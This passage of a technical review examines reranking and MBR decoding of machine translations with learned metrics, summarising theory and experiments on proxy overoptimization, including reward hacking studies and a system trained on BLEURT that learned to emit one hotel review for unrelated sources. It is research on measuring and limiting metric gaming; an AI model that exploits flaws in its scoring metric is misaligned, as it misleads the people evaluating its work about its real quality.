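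The top of the curve is nearly flat, so 16 candidates do about as well as 128 with an eighth of the computation. With 1,000 candidates, the result is clearly worse than with 128 and only a little better than with four.

Like the true gain in the normal model, the αd term grows roughly with the square root of log n. The βd² term causes the decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, so a stronger system may not tolerate larger pools.

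The gold model is a weak point of the design because it has the same type of architecture as the proxies and may share some of their errors. The experiment would count any shared errors as true quality, so the decline could start earlier with human judges.

### How many turning points the curve can have

Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to data. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues try to derive the curve's general shape from how best-of-n works (*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025).

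They start by replacing each score with its percentile u among all the outputs the system might write, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. This keeps the ranking, so the same candidate wins. The winner is below percentile u only if all n candidates are, which has probability uⁿ. Its percentile therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true quality of outputs at percentile u, the winner's expected quality is

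f(n) = ∫ r(u) × n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to 1

Raising n shifts weight from lower percentiles to higher ones. The dividing line is u = e^(−1/n), which is about the 90th percentile for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. Adding candidates helps only if the outputs above this line are better, on a suitably weighted average, than those below it.

From this orderly shift, Khalaf and colleagues conclude that f(n) either moves in only one direction or has exactly one turning point. If true quality peaks, they call the value of n at the peak the hacking threshold. They assume that draws are independent, that scores have no ties, and that true quality is bounded and never negative.

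These assumptions are not quite sufficient. Suppose a translation is correct only if the metric ranks it between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. The chance of choosing a correct one rises from 9% with one candidate to 71% with 25, falls to 6% with 500 and rises again to 63% with 10,000, so it has two turning points. The conclusion does hold if r(u) itself changes direction at most once, for example if quality rises with the score up to some percentile and falls beyond it. That is plausible for a metric with one kind of blind spot at the top of its scale, and less so for one with several.

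Even with this extra condition, the theorem allows true quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A team that sees quality start to drop can take the pool size at that point as the best one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a drop.

In a first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built in a disagreement between score and true quality. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with the small language model Pythia-1.4B and scored them with a reward model. They then defined true quality as equal to the score, except among the top-scoring responses, where it fell as the score rose. As n increased, the true quality of the responses chosen by best-of-n rose and then fell. This confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

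A second, more realistic experiment took its true scores from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels corrupted, and repeated each training run four times. The proxies then ranked 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. In others it fell from the start, so not reranking gave the best results.

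### Coverage and the best pool size

The best pool size also depends on how often the system writes something good. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the system writes y for the source x, and π*(y | x) the probability that an ideal system would. Then

C = average of π*(y | x) / π(y | x), over outputs y of the ideal system

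If the ideal system always writes one particular translation and the real system produces it once in 50 attempts, C is 50. Reranking then needs at least about 50 candidates to have a good chance of finding that translation.

For the metric, Huang and colleagues use its root-mean-square error ε on the system's ordinary outputs. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they prove that the quality lost relative to the ideal system is at most about

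C/N + ε√N

The C/N term shrinks as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good candidate. The ε√N term grows because a metric with a small average error can still be badly wrong on rare outputs, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. For example, a metric with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could overrate 1% of outputs by 0.5 and be perfect on the rest, since 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05². A pool of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one of these overrated outputs.

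The two terms balance when the pool size N is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the metric's error ε raises the best pool size by about 60%. A system that rarely produces good translations needs a larger pool, which also exposes it to more of the metric's errors.

The bound describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently large N, some combination of system, metric and true quality produces a loss of about ε√N. A particular metric may not behave this way. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they picked answers with the reward model OASST, and the accuracy of several language models first improved and then got worse as N grew.

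### Whether decline is inevitable

The theories reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different things about the outputs at the top of the metric's scale. If the metric's errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, true quality never declines. Gao and colleagues' curve must eventually fall whenever β is positive, but it describes only particular reward models. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", also allows steady improvement. None of these results shows that reranking with a given metric must eventually lower true quality. The guarantees against a decline assume that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think reward models violate this assumption in practice.

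A test from September 2026 adds the amount of training data to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a metric that has learned from M pairwise comparisons. If true quality is normal with standard deviation σ, they prove that no selection method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-128, K is 3.86, and the part of the limit that depends on K is 2.78σ, slightly above the 2.59σ that a perfect metric would gain. Once K exceeds the logarithm, stronger selection no longer raises the limit. In this theory, a metric with too little training data makes the gain level off, and a decline is possible but not necessary.

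The experiment repeated Gao and colleagues' design on a larger scale. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each proxy chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true quality, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and growth in direct proportion to M explained only 57%. The exact form therefore remains uncertain for those proxies, but √(log M) fit the larger ones better.

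Under either form, extra training data helps slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data-dependent part of the limit by only 37%. The fitted law gives the height of the peak but not how fast quality falls beyond it. Like the earlier experiments, this one used a model as the standard of quality, and Aouad and colleagues propose testing the law with human preferences next.

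## What metrics miss, especially among the best outputs

Whether a larger pool helps or harms depends largely on which translations the metric overrates, and only experiments can identify those for a real metric. Researchers have found some specific faults, such as penalizing wrong numbers too little. They have also found a more general fault that appears when nearly all the candidates are good, as is now common in machine translation.

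### Wrong numbers and names

MBR decoding is convenient for looking for a metric's blind spots because it picks whatever the metric scores highest in a large and varied pool. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) uses it to examine COMET. Amrhein and Sennrich drew 100 random translations of each sentence in a German–English test set, in both directions, and used MBR to choose among them with COMET, BLEU or chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words.

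In one German sentence, a band member called Green leaves in 1970. MBR with chrF++ kept the right year, but MBR with COMET chose "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980". In several cases like this, most of the 100 candidates had the correct number or name, so the vote among them should have favoured it.

Amrhein and Sennrich then checked the number mismatches by hand. About 4.5% of numbers were wrong in outputs chosen with BLEU or chrF++, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for a 2021 version trained on MQM scores. In translations from English to German, personal names also matched the reference less often in outputs chosen with COMET than in those chosen with BLEU or chrF++.

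An earlier WMT test had found that COMET mostly scored a correct translation higher than one with swapped numbers. The two results are compatible because candidates in a real pool differ in many ways at once, so a metric must also penalise a wrong number heavily enough to outweigh the other differences. To measure this, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to a human translation and scored each version against the same 100 candidates. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068 and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Two correct human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so an ordinary difference in phrasing could outweigh a wrong year. Scoring against human references made COMET more sensitive to all three changes, but it was still least sensitive to numbers.

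Retraining the metric helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples to the original 640,000. The new examples had corrupted numbers or names and were given lowered scores. With the largest penalty they tried, several kinds of number and name error lowered the metric's score more than the same error in a noun, but a single wrong digit still lowered it too little. MBR with the retrained metric still got more numbers wrong than MBR with BLEU.

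These experiments cover two old versions of COMET and one language pair. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained language model inside COMET represents different numbers too similarly. If so, other metrics built on such models could have the same weakness, but the experiments do not show that MetricX or LLM judges have it.

### A hotel review that fits every source text

Training a translation system to maximise a metric can expose faults in the metric that reranking would rarely reveal, because the system can learn to write sentences it would never have produced before. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained systems on six metrics in six translation directions. Training the English-to-German system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero. The system had learned to output a clumsy German hotel review, praising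 the location and the staff, for many unrelated source texts. Two versions of the review, differing by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities as a quality score, had a comparable fault. A system trained on it produced the word "Mallorca!" over and over. Training on COMET, or on the similar metric UniTE, lowered BLEU but did not cause this kind of collapse. Yan and colleagues attribute the BLEURT failure partly to the many hotel reviews in the translation training data.

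They also found that metrics built on the same pretrained model, such as COMET and UniTE, tend to agree, so selecting outputs with one and evaluating them with another is a poor choice.

An ordinary system will practically never write such a universal translation, but a system tuned on a metric is more likely to. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested several 2025 metrics, including MetricX-25, on translations from Japanese to Chinese. In an earlier edition of the test, some metrics had given the same few scores to a great many different translations, which resembles the BLEURT fault. The 2025 metrics did not do this. But Knowles and colleagues did not train systems to search for universal translations, so their test cannot rule them out for these metrics.

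Metrics also still failed on very bad output in other ways. One 2025 metric gave similar scores to the systems entered at WMT and to a system that produced almost pure nonsense. MetricX-25 ranked some of the weakest systems in the wrong order. When the target language was Chinese, it scored a text written entirely in English above one that mixed English with Chinese in 16 of 18 cases.

Output in the wrong language is a realistic problem for rerankers because language models do produce it. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic. QE metrics would probably fail to penalize this, since their input usually doesn't specify the target language. Copying the source is less of a risk, at least with CometKiwi-XL, which gave copied source texts an average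 score of 0.23 and human translations 0.55.

### Length

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested QE metrics for two length effects. For the first, they took professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages and joined consecutive segments into passages of one to five segments. The passages contained no errors, so their scores should not have changed with length. All six metrics scored the longest passages lower than the shortest in every language. On a 100-point scale, where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points, the drop was between 4 and 8 points for MetricX-24 QE and between 1.8 and 8.6 for an LLM judge based on Gemini-2.5-Pro.

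This penalty should have little effect on reranking, because all the candidates translate the same source and their scores drop by similar amounts. It matters more when developers use QE to filter training data, because it favors short texts over long correct ones.

The second effect does matter for reranking. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write several versions of each translation, then kept 1,759 pairs of versions that differed in length but that two professional annotators both judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric would prefer the shorter version half the time.

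| QE metric | Preferred the shorter version, from English | Preferred the shorter version, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| LLM judge, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| LLM judge, Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| LLM judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

On average, the learned metrics favored shorter versions and the Gemini judge favored longer ones, but the results differed widely between languages. For Japanese to English, CometKiwi chose the shorter version 76% of the time.

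If a team reranks with one learned metric and evaluates with another, both may favor short translations. A Gemini judge would favor longer ones and might give the same outputs lower scores. A different type of metric is therefore less likely to repeat the reranking metric's bias, but it may still have its own.

Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX-24's penalty on long passages to its training data, in which long texts without errors are rare. Larger versions of the metric were no less biased towards short translations. Training a version to predict errors per unit of length reduced the penalty on passages of more than three segments. Zhang and colleagues did not test MetricX-25, so it is unclear whether the newer version has the same bias.

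### Translations without major errors

Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, studied how metrics handle good translations in general, rather than the particular features discussed so far. They used MQM scores with the sign reversed, so 0 is the best score. They counted a translation as high-quality if it scored above −5, which excludes any with a major error. Such translations are common. In their WMT data, 19% to 63% of translations had no errors at all, depending on the language pair and the type of text.

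The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between metric scores and human scores for English to German. GEMBA-MQM is an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4 to mark errors.

| Metric | All translations together | Translations of the same source | Same source, high-quality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| CometKiwi | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
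| MetricX-23 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

A reranker compares translations of the same source, so the first column is a weak indicator of how well it will choose. Every learned metric does worse in the second column and much worse in the third.

Squaring the correlation, as in the normal model, gives COMET a real share of 21% among all translations of a source and 4% among the high-quality ones. These figures are rough. Noise in the human scores lowers them, but the translations came from different systems and probably vary more in quality than candidates from a single system, which raises the figures.

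Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether metrics give perfect translations a perfect score. They rescaled the scores so that the maximum was 1, and counted 0.99 or higher as perfect. Nine of the 15 metrics, including COMET, BLEURT and BLEU, did not give error-free translations such a score.

The metrics that did reach the top of their scales failed to give top scores to some error-free translations and gave them to some that contained errors. From English to German, MetricX-23 gave top scores to only 33% of the error-free translations. GEMBA-MQM gave them to 70%, but 48% of all the translations it scored highest contained errors that human annotators had marked. From Chinese to English, 63% did. GEMBA-MQM especially tended to overrate translations by GPT-4, the model it runs on.

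A metric harms reranking when it underrates a perfect candidate and overrates a flawed one in the same pool, for example by scoring the perfect one 0.95 and the flawed one 1.

### Ranking the WMT25 translations

A newer test by Wu and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam found an even weaker relationship. It used human ESA scores from WMT25 for 198 texts translated from English to Chinese and 200 from English to Russian. For each text, the researchers randomly picked eight translations, each from a different system, and compared the metrics' rankings with the ranking from human scores.

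They report Kendall correlations, calculated as the percentage of translation pairs that a metric puts in the right order minus the percentage it puts in the wrong order, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. CometKiwi-23-XXL was the best conventional metric, with 5.2 for Chinese and 8.6 for Russian. The best LLM judges reached 23.1 and 30.8. If there were no ties, 5.2 would mean that the metric ordered 52.6% of pairs correctly, and 23.1 would mean 61.6%.

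A reranker mainly needs to find the best candidate, and on that measure the judges' lead was less consistent. Choosing at random would pick the best of eight translations 12.5% of the time.

| | Best found, English to Chinese | Best found, English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash as judge, with reasoning | 17.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with reasoning | 22.2% | 35.5% |

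For Russian, the judges found the best translation about twice as often as the metric did. For Chinese, MetricX-24 found the best translation for one more of the 198 texts than Gemini did, even though Gemini's overall ranking was much better.

The weak correlations are partly due to noise in the human scores. Kocmi and colleagues report that annotators' scores correlated with each other at only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian. If those figures applied here, even a perfect metric would correlate at only about 0.61 with the average of two Chinese ratings (the square root of 2 × 0.23 / 1.23). For normally distributed scores, that is a Kendall correlation of about 42 for Chinese, and the equivalent for Russian is about 52. The conventional metrics fall far below these limits, and noisy ratings cannot explain why the judges did so much better on the same texts.

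Other features of the test may have worsened the metrics' results. The metrics date from 2022 to 2024, and they scored whole paragraphs, although researchers have mostly tested such metrics on single sentences. Some WMT25 systems had also used learned metrics in training or reranking. If the metrics overrated those systems, as the theory predicts, this would have lowered the correlations further. The test shows that these metrics rank current systems' translations poorly, but it doesn't separate the possible causes.

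### Why good candidates are harder to rank

A metric can become less useful as systems improve, even if its errors stay the same size. In the normal model, this happens when the spread in quality, s_Q, shrinks while the spread of the metric's errors, s_E, stays at 1. The table uses pools of 128 candidates.

| Spread in quality (s_Q) | Correlation of score and quality | Apparent gain | True gain | Real share |
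|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.90 | 0.58 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 2.67 | 0.16 | 6% |

From the first row to the last, the true gain falls by 91% but the apparent gain falls by only 27%, so a team that looked only at the metric would conclude that reranking still worked nearly as well as before. The overstatement grows from 1.83 to 2.5. In the last row, a competing system with greedy decoding needs a true quality of only 0.2 to be better than the reranked system, yet it would score about 2.5 points lower on the metric.

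This calculation assumes that the errors do not shrink along with the differences in quality. If both halved, the real share would stay at 50%. Agrawal and colleagues' results suggest that quality differences shrink faster than errors. COMET's correlation of 0.46 among all translations of a source implies that s_Q is about 0.52 times s_E, while its correlation of 0.20 among the high-quality ones implies that s_Q is about 0.21 times s_E.

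*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) separated MQM errors into adequacy errors, where a translation fails to convey the source's meaning, and fluency errors, where it reads unnaturally. Current metrics tracked adequacy more closely. The WMT tests of metrics favor such metrics because the systems in them differ more in adequacy than in fluency. A ranking by total MQM score agreed with a ranking by adequacy alone on 96% of system pairs, but with a ranking by fluency on only 76%. When all the candidates convey the meaning correctly, they are likely to differ mainly in fluency and style, which these metrics track less well.

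Ties add to the problem. If every candidate in a pool is error-free, no choice can improve the MQM score, but a metric that scores them slightly differently will still produce a winner and an apparent gain. With s_Q = 0, s_E = 1 and 128 candidates, this gain averages 2.59, all of which is metric error. LLM judges can declare ties, but some declare them too readily. In the Amsterdam test, 59% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's direct verdicts for Chinese were ties, compared with 14% for the newer Gemini-3.5-Flash.

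Metrics can also compress the upper part of the scale. Knowles and colleagues found that COMET-22 and some newer metrics used only a small part of their range for the strong WMT systems. Compression alone doesn't change the ranking, but it makes real differences look tiny. Once several candidates reach the maximum score, the metric can no longer distinguish them.

### Few systems and a narrow range

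The claim that metrics fail on the best systems has been overstated in the past. An analysis of WMT's 2019 results found that, for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation between metric and human scores fell as the comparison narrowed to the best systems. It was near zero or negative when only the top four were left.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, objected that a correlation over four systems is too unstable to show this. They calculated the correlation for successive groups of four or eight systems, moving from the worst to the best. For German-to-English translation, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgement on the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 on the top four. These two groups share three systems, so replacing one system reversed the result. Across language pairs, the correlation showed no consistent trend as the systems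 got better.

The high correlations over all systems were unreliable too, because one or two very bad systems could produce them. For English to German translation, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 across all 22 systems and −0.01 without the two outliers. Some of the apparent decline in correlation among the top systems may therefore come from outliers inflating the correlation over all systems.

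Having few systems is much less of a problem in the newer studies. Agrawal and colleagues averaged over many source texts and repeated their comparison on samples of equal size. The Amsterdam test used 28 pairs of translations for each text, or more than 5,500 pairs per language. These pairs are not independent, but the result doesn't depend on just four data points.

The narrow range of scores is a more serious objection. Correlation falls when the translations being compared are similar, even if the metric's errors are unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues' high-quality translations all scored between −5 and 0, and many were tied, so their figures don't prove that metrics make larger errors on good translations.

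For reranking, though, the narrow range of quality is part of the problem. When the available candidates are nearly equal in quality, the metric's errors largely decide which one is chosen. Mathur and colleagues' objection therefore weakens the claim that metrics deteriorate at the top, but not the claim that choices among good candidates are unreliable. The Amsterdam results also show that the narrow range only partly explains the metrics' poor rankings, since the LLM judges ranked the same translations much better.

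### What error marking leaves out

The human scores behind these comparisons can also fail to separate the best translations. MQM gives any translation without errors the best possible score, whether it is merely correct or beautifully written. ESA's overall score leaves more room for judgement, but annotators give it just after marking errors. They also judge many translations one at a time. Agrawal and colleagues note that people might score translations differently if they compared several at once, as in the side-by-side version of ESA that Zouhar and colleagues tested.

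This ceiling may have distorted the results for literary texts at WMT25, which received the highest scores of any type of text. From English to Chinese, the best system averaged 98.3 out of 100 on literature, 87.7 on news and 83.7 on transcribed speech. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the literary texts may have been easier, because the organisers had too few stories to select difficult passages as they did for news and speech. Their other explanation is that annotators may have given high scores to error-free translations that missed the author's voice.

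The WMT25 report also describes an attempt to credit good writing directly. A machine translation researcher with translation experience annotated Serbian translations of 40 English documents, with eight system versions and one human version of each. Besides errors, the researcher marked "rewards", passages that departed from the source's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural.

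| Translation | Words in errors | Words in rewards | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 5.8% | 3.6% | 97.8 |
| Human | 7.8% | 4.2% | 96.4 |
| GemTrans | 9.6% | 5.7% | 96.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 1.0% | 92.6 |

The total score is 100 minus the error percentage plus the reward percentage. Counting only errors puts GPT-4.1 ahead of GemTrans, a system with many grammatical mistakes but the most idiomatic passages. Counting rewards as well reverses their order. Translations with similar error rates can therefore differ greatly in how well they are written. The scores don't settle which system is better, because there was only one annotator and the decision to weigh a rewarded word as much as a faulty one was arbitrary.

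Error-based scores, which many learned metrics are trained on, contain little information about what separates an excellent translation from one that is only correct. Researchers who check a reranker's choices with the same kind of score can miss this difference too, because the MQM score doesn't change when the reranker replaces an idiomatic sentence with a plain but accurate one.

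## What other metrics and human raters say about reranked translations

Reranking with a learned metric did well in an early test with professional raters. Freitag and colleagues, the first to use such metrics in MBR decoding, trained a translation model with 375 million parameters on about 57 million sentence pairs. They drew 1,000 random samples from the model for each sentence in a 2021 news test set and used MBR with each of several metrics to choose one. Nine professional translators then used MQM to mark errors in the chosen translations, in ordinary beam search output and in a human translation.

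The table gives results for English to German. Freitag and colleagues used two versions of BLEURT, and also YiSi, which compares words by their meaning in context.

| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
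| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Both versions of BLEURT lowered the error score significantly, by 23% and 18%. With v0.2, major errors in terminology fell from 151 to 98, awkward phrasings from 66 to 46, mistranslations from 70 to 58 and omissions from 18 to 7. From German to English, the error score fell from 0.345 to 0.272, but not significantly. There was little left to fix in that direction because beam search already had a lower error score than the human translation, which contained some critical errors.

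BLEU fell by up to 8.9 points when translations were selected with BLEURT, even though the translations got better. Beam search output also scored higher on BLEU than the human translation. A drop in BLEU after reranking is therefore weak evidence that the translations got worse, at least for a high-resource language pair like this one.

BLEURT correctly indicated that reranking improved the translations, but it overstated the improvement. It scored its own selections at 79.0 and the human translation at 75.6, although the human translation's error score was less than a quarter of theirs. So metric bias was already visible in the experiment that gave the strongest evidence for reranking. Each version of BLEURT also scored its own selections higher than the other version's, whereas the translators found slightly fewer errors in the older version's selections.

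### Failures in the same study

Freitag and colleagues repeated the English-to-German test with a weaker model of 93 million parameters. This time three professional translators gave each translation a score from 0 to 6, where higher is better. With the larger model, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 had raised this score from 4.47 to 4.67. With the smaller model, it lowered the score from 4.31 to 3.55, even though its BLEURT score rose from 69.7 to 70.5.

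MBR uses the samples both as candidates and as stand-in references, so either use could have caused the failure. To test each use separately, the researchers mixed the two models' samples. Choosing among the larger model's candidates, with the smaller model's samples as references, gave a BLEURT score of 76.2, while the reverse gave 73.0. The quality of the candidates seems to matter more, though nobody rated the mixed versions by hand.

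Best-of-N with a QE metric failed even with the larger model. Freitag and colleagues used the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE, then among the best QE metrics, to pick from the same 1,000 samples.

| Translation | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | Human score (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Best of 1,000, COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
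| Best of 1,000, COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |
| Human translation | 39.7 | 11.4 | – |

A team that selected translations with the 2021 version and checked them with the 2020 version would have seen a gain of 7.5 points over beam search and a score above the human translation's. Yet the raters scored these translations a full point below beam search. Selecting with the 2020 version and checking with the 2021 version would have misled the team in the same way, because the two versions' errors are correlated.

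Some of the chosen translations had crucial errors, and others had nothing to do with the source text. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the sampling method was the cause, because it put no limit on how improbable a sample could be. In MBR, a candidate unrelated to the source gets a low average because it resembles none of the others, but best-of-N lacks this protection. Metrics that compare translations with a human reference mostly detected the problem. BLEU, for instance, fell from 34.3 to 20.1 and 15.2.

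### Gemini translations in 14 language pairs

Kovacs and colleagues tested reranking on translations from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a large language model. They drew 128 samples for each input across 14 language pairs, selected translations with many different metrics, and scored each metric's selections with many metrics. Selecting with MetricX cut the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66 and raised xCOMET-XXL from 82.3 to 85.5, but lowered BLEU from 26.4 to 18.1.

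These scores resemble those from the successful experiment with BLEURT. In both experiments, the selection metric rose sharply and BLEU fell by eight or nine points. Anyone who had learned from the earlier study to discount BLEU would have expected human raters to like the new translations too, especially since xCOMET also rose.

Kovacs and colleagues had 400 segments in each of six language pairs annotated by human raters under MQM. In these ratings, reranking with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in some cases it was significantly worse. Compared with the human ratings, learned metrics overrated translations selected with the same metric and also those selected with other learned metrics. The rise in xCOMET therefore did not confirm that the rise in MetricX reflected better translations.

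Only one rater scored each translation, so the individual scores are noisy and could hide a small improvement in any one language pair. But there is no obvious reason for the noise to favor greedy decoding, and it can't easily explain why large metric gains came without a general improvement in the human scores. The study also made many comparisons, across several metrics and six language pairs, so an isolated significant loss deserves less weight than the overall pattern. A more serious limit is that all the translations came from one model, which is now old.

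Kovacs and colleagues suggest that reranking used to help largely by improving fluency. Older systems often wrote awkward sentences, and a learned metric could pick out the smoother ones. Gemini already writes fluently, so reranking has little room to improve fluency, but it can still select a less accurate translation.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Freitag and colleagues found that reranking removed mistranslations and omissions as well as awkward phrasing, so the older gains were not all in fluency. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues found that current metrics track adequacy more closely than fluency, which suggests that accuracy would hold up better than style. Testing the explanation properly would require reranking the output of systems that differ in fluency and counting accuracy and fluency errors separately.

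Human raters gave higher ratings to translations selected with several metrics at once than to those selected with one. Selection with a single metric had presumably missed some better translations, so the candidates were probably not the whole problem.

### Cross-checking metrics on English to Chinese

Pombal and colleagues studied what causes such disagreements between metrics. They used Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, with only 20 candidates per sentence. The table shows results for English to Chinese, where the effects were clearest.

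| Decoding | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.97 | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

COMET and BLEURT each scored their own selections highest and the other's slightly below greedy decoding. MetricX scored both above greedy, and the lexical metrics scored both far below it. This table could therefore be used to justify almost any choice of decoding method. In the other three directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, the learned metrics agreed about MBR, though this might only mean that they shared the same errors. Larger pools of 50 candidates and a model ten times the size led to similar conclusions.

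To see what a normal improvement looks like, the researchers first compared the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower with the 7-billion one, using greedy decoding for both. A larger model translates better for reasons unrelated to COMET. For more than 70% of sentences, chrF and COMET moved in the same direction.

They then compared the 7-billion-parameter model with and without COMET-based MBR. COMET and chrF still agreed for about 63% of sentences. For about 33%, COMET favored the reranked translation and chrF did not, which leaves around 4% where the disagreement went the other way. Reranking therefore made disagreement slightly more common and almost entirely one-sided.

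A reranked sentence gained almost 2 points on COMET with no change in its chrF score. According to a published conversion from metric differences to human preferences, human raters would prefer a system with that lead 95% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn against applying the conversion here, because it assumes that nobody selected the outputs with COMET.

The chrF comparison alone can't show that COMET was wrong, because lexical metrics tend to underrate translations chosen by learned metrics. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating real improvement from bias remains an open task. They also made a similar comparison using human scores from WMT's 2024 contest. They compared a Tower system that used COMET for MBR with four systems that had not used COMET, and for contrast did the same with GPT-4, which raters had placed first in this direction. COMET again overrated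 the Tower system relative to the human scores. This is stronger evidence of bias, though Tower and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides reranking.

### Related metrics and LLM judges

The distortion also affected metrics that were not used for selection. When Pombal and colleagues selected translations with BLEURT, COMET scores were again too high for a given change in chrF, though less so than when they selected with COMET. This is hard to see in the table of averages, because average COMET fell slightly, from 87.22 to 87.06. But chrF fell by more than four points, and the relationship between the two metrics in the comparison of large and small models suggests that COMET should have fallen further.

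LLM judges behaved the same way. Pombal and colleagues ran MBR on Chinese-to-English translation with two of them. Prometheus 2 is a general-purpose judge, and InstructScore lists a translation's errors and deducts points for them, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Decoding | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
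| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge scored its own selections highest by a wide margin. Each also scored the other's selections slightly above greedy decoding, while COMET and chrF fell. Replacing a learned metric with an LLM judge therefore doesn't remove the problem if the same judge or a similar one also evaluates the output. Both judges are small by current standards, and the experiment had no human ratings, so it gives little idea of how a stronger judge would do.

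A more recent experiment by Soetedjo and colleagues found the same pattern with more selection metrics. They used each of five metrics to select among 256 English-to-German candidates from M2M100, a small multilingual model. COMET scores rose most when COMET was used for selection (8.0 points), and BLEURT scores rose most when BLEURT was used (7.4 points). Changing the variant of MBR made little difference. They conclude that MBR overfits whichever metric it uses.

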